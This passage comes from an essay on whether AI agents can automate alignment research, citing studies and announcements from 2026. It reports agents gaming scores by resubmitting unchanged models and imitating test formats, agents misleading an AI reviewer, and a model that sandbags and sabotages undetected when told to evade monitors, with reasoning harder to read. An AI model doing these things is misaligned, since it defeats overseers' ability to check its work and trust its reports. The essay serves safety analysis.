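Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the main study, or 2.4%. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In ten it made training data that imitated the format of a test, and in eight it tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved its plans. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating, and none became a method that the researchers reported. But the 2.4% includes only detected cheating, and the model that reviewed the suspicious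 cases was Opus 4.8 itself, which may share the agents' blind spots.

### Two rejected papers

The agents did much worse without a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was trained on. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and additional computing power. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results.

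Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, giving scores of two and one out of six. The agents had surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computers and run hundreds of experiments with almost no help, but they had interpreted the results poorly. They dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half their credit unspent.

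Criticism didn't help much. The agents could consult an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft and found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again with a better design. One agent tested a handful of signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would, which the human reviewer called "a huge leap".

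Giving up too early after a negative result would be especially dangerous in alignment research. A safety test that finds nothing wrong is a negative result, and a researcher who makes this mistake may declare a dangerous system safe.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the agents readily gave up exciting claims that their data didn't support, so the problem was competence rather than honesty. But the study covered only two questions, and the reviewers, who had already chosen their own approaches, knew that AI had written the papers. A further run on one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all the failures. OpenAI has since released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, which might do better.

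OpenAI's figures are broadly consistent with this mixture of strengths and weaknesses. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human work in its research organisation. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. The agents also did very little high-level planning. OpenAI used an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded, and describes its measurements as preliminary.

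AI is therefore already useful for alignment research when people can specify what success looks like, and it does much of the labour in other projects. It hasn't yet shown the judgement that Carlsmith's alignment MVP would need. That could change quickly, but greater competence wouldn't by itself make automated researchers trustworthy. In the same announcement, OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to automate AI research fully and safely. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

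### Better behaved and harder to read

Astra shows why trust is difficult to measure. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. But its reasoning is also harder to monitor, because it has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating.

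When testers told Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected too. OpenAI found no sign that it was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. These tests show that Astra can do these things when asked, but not that it would choose to. Still, if the next model is flagged less often, developers will find it harder to tell whether it behaves better or reveals less.

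Astra also uses looped Transformers, which can pass information through the same layers several times before producing each word. This lets a model do more of its thinking without writing it down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. If written reasoning disappears, AI researchers will lose one of their main advantages over emulations.

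### Wrong without lying

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that even honest AI researchers could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong. They imagine each generation of AI helping to estimate how likely the next one is to be scheming. If the estimate looks low enough, people deploy the new generation, which then helps to assess its successor. If, for illustration, each assessment had an independent 2% chance of hiding a fatal error, the chance of at least one such error in ten assessments would be about 18%.

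Developers can misjudge the combined evidence even when every study is sound. Suppose a system passes four safety tests, each with a 20% chance of being misleading. If the tests are independent, the chance that all four mislead is about 1 in 600. But if all four depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and would all mislead if it were, the chance is at least 5%, about thirty times higher. To avoid this error, someone has to notice the shared assumption, and no benchmark rewards an AI for noticing it.

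Humans make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI errors could be harder to catch. These reasons don't all apply equally to emulations.

| Why errors may be hard to catch | AI researchers | Emulated researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards work that looks right | Remaining errors tend to be those reviewers miss | Less of a problem, unless employers copy whoever pleases reviewers most |
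| Mistakes are unlike human ones | Likely | Unlikely if the copy is faithful |
| Arguments are beyond human reviewers | Likely as AI becomes more capable | Possible after enhancement or centuries of subjective work |
| There is too much research to check | Likely | Likely with many fast copies |
| Researchers share the same blind spots | Likely when they share training and data | Likely when they are copies of a few people |

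Emulations have their clearest advantage in the second row. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher, or a faithful copy of one, would be unlikely to do that. Emulations have no such advantage in the last two rows, because those problems result from having a great many fast and similar researchers, which is what makes both plans attractive.
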